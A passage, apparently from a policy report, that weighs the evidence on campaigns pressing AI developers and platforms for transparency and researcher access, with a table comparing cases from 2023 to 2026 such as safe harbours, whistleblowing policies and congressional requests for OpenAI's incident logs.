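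Campaigners also write much of the record. AIWI is the main source on its own campaign, and the safe-harbour paper is the source for OpenAI's reason for changing its policy. Campaigners have an incentive to claim credit, since donors and future signatories want to back people who succeed. Wiblin calls the record of such pressure "pretty remarkable for the modest amount of effort", but he was urging more people to take up the work. Companies have the opposite incentive, because admitting that they gave way invites further requests. A developer may therefore prefer to say that a change was already under way, as OpenAI did about its whistleblowing policy. Either side could be right in that case.

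Campaigners also choose requests they think they can win. AIWI asked for a document without trade secrets, not the complaints staff had made. The success rate of such requests is weak evidence of whether evaluators could get incident logs or results from internal models, which they want much more.

The table compares the campaigns and the requests by public officials. It covers only cases that became public, so a success rate calculated from it would be unreliable.

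| Campaign | Who asked, and how they organised | What they wanted | Comparison or date | What happened | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe harbours, March 2024 | Academics; a paper, then an open letter | No lawsuits or account suspensions for good-faith testing | Chart of company policies; no known date | OpenAI widened its policy after seeing a draft | Private persuasion, not signatures |
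| Flaw reporting, March 2025 | 34 authors linked to 24 organisations | Standard reports, legal protection, rewards and a coordination centre | Neither known | Effect on companies unclear | Existing bug bounty programmes |
| Whistleblowing policies, July 2025 | AIWI with more than 35 signatories | Published policies, then evidence that they work | Table of six companies; no known date | Anthropic published part of its policy; OpenAI expanded its own | SB 53, the Future of Life Institute's index and plans already made |
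| Foundation Model Transparency Index, 2023 to 2025 | A small university team; repeated scoring | Answers to 100 questions | Public scores; regular editions | Average rose from 37 to 58, then fell to 41 | Changes in method, questions and companies scored |
| Ethical AI coalition, since 2022 | 64 investors and 14 civil society groups, under the World Benchmarking Alliance | Stronger policies, oversight and disclosure | Companies' responses published in 2025 | Membership grew; effect on disclosure unclear | Customers and new laws |
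| OpenAI's restructuring, 2025 | Attorneys general of California and Delaware | Conditions for not objecting | OpenAI needed their agreement | 20 concessions, including an annual report | Legal powers that evaluators lack |
| Letter to the President, July 2026 | 15 signatories led by two advocacy groups | A government investigation with independent auditors | Neither | METR and Redwood investigated by agreement with OpenAI; government response unclear | METR's own request to OpenAI |
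| OpenAI's incident logs, August 2026 | Members of Congress led by Greg Casar | Logs and answers to detailed questions | Deadline of 15 September in the second letter | OpenAI replied without the logs | Security risks; no subpoena |
| Twitter's data, 2023 | Researchers and nonprofits; a public letter | Continued affordable access | Twitter's own closing date | Twitter ended free academic access | Need for revenue |
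| CrowdTangle, 2024 | Research and advocacy groups; a letter organised by Mozilla | Keep the tool until January 2025 | Date but no comparison | Meta closed it in August 2024 | A replacement tool; embarrassing data |
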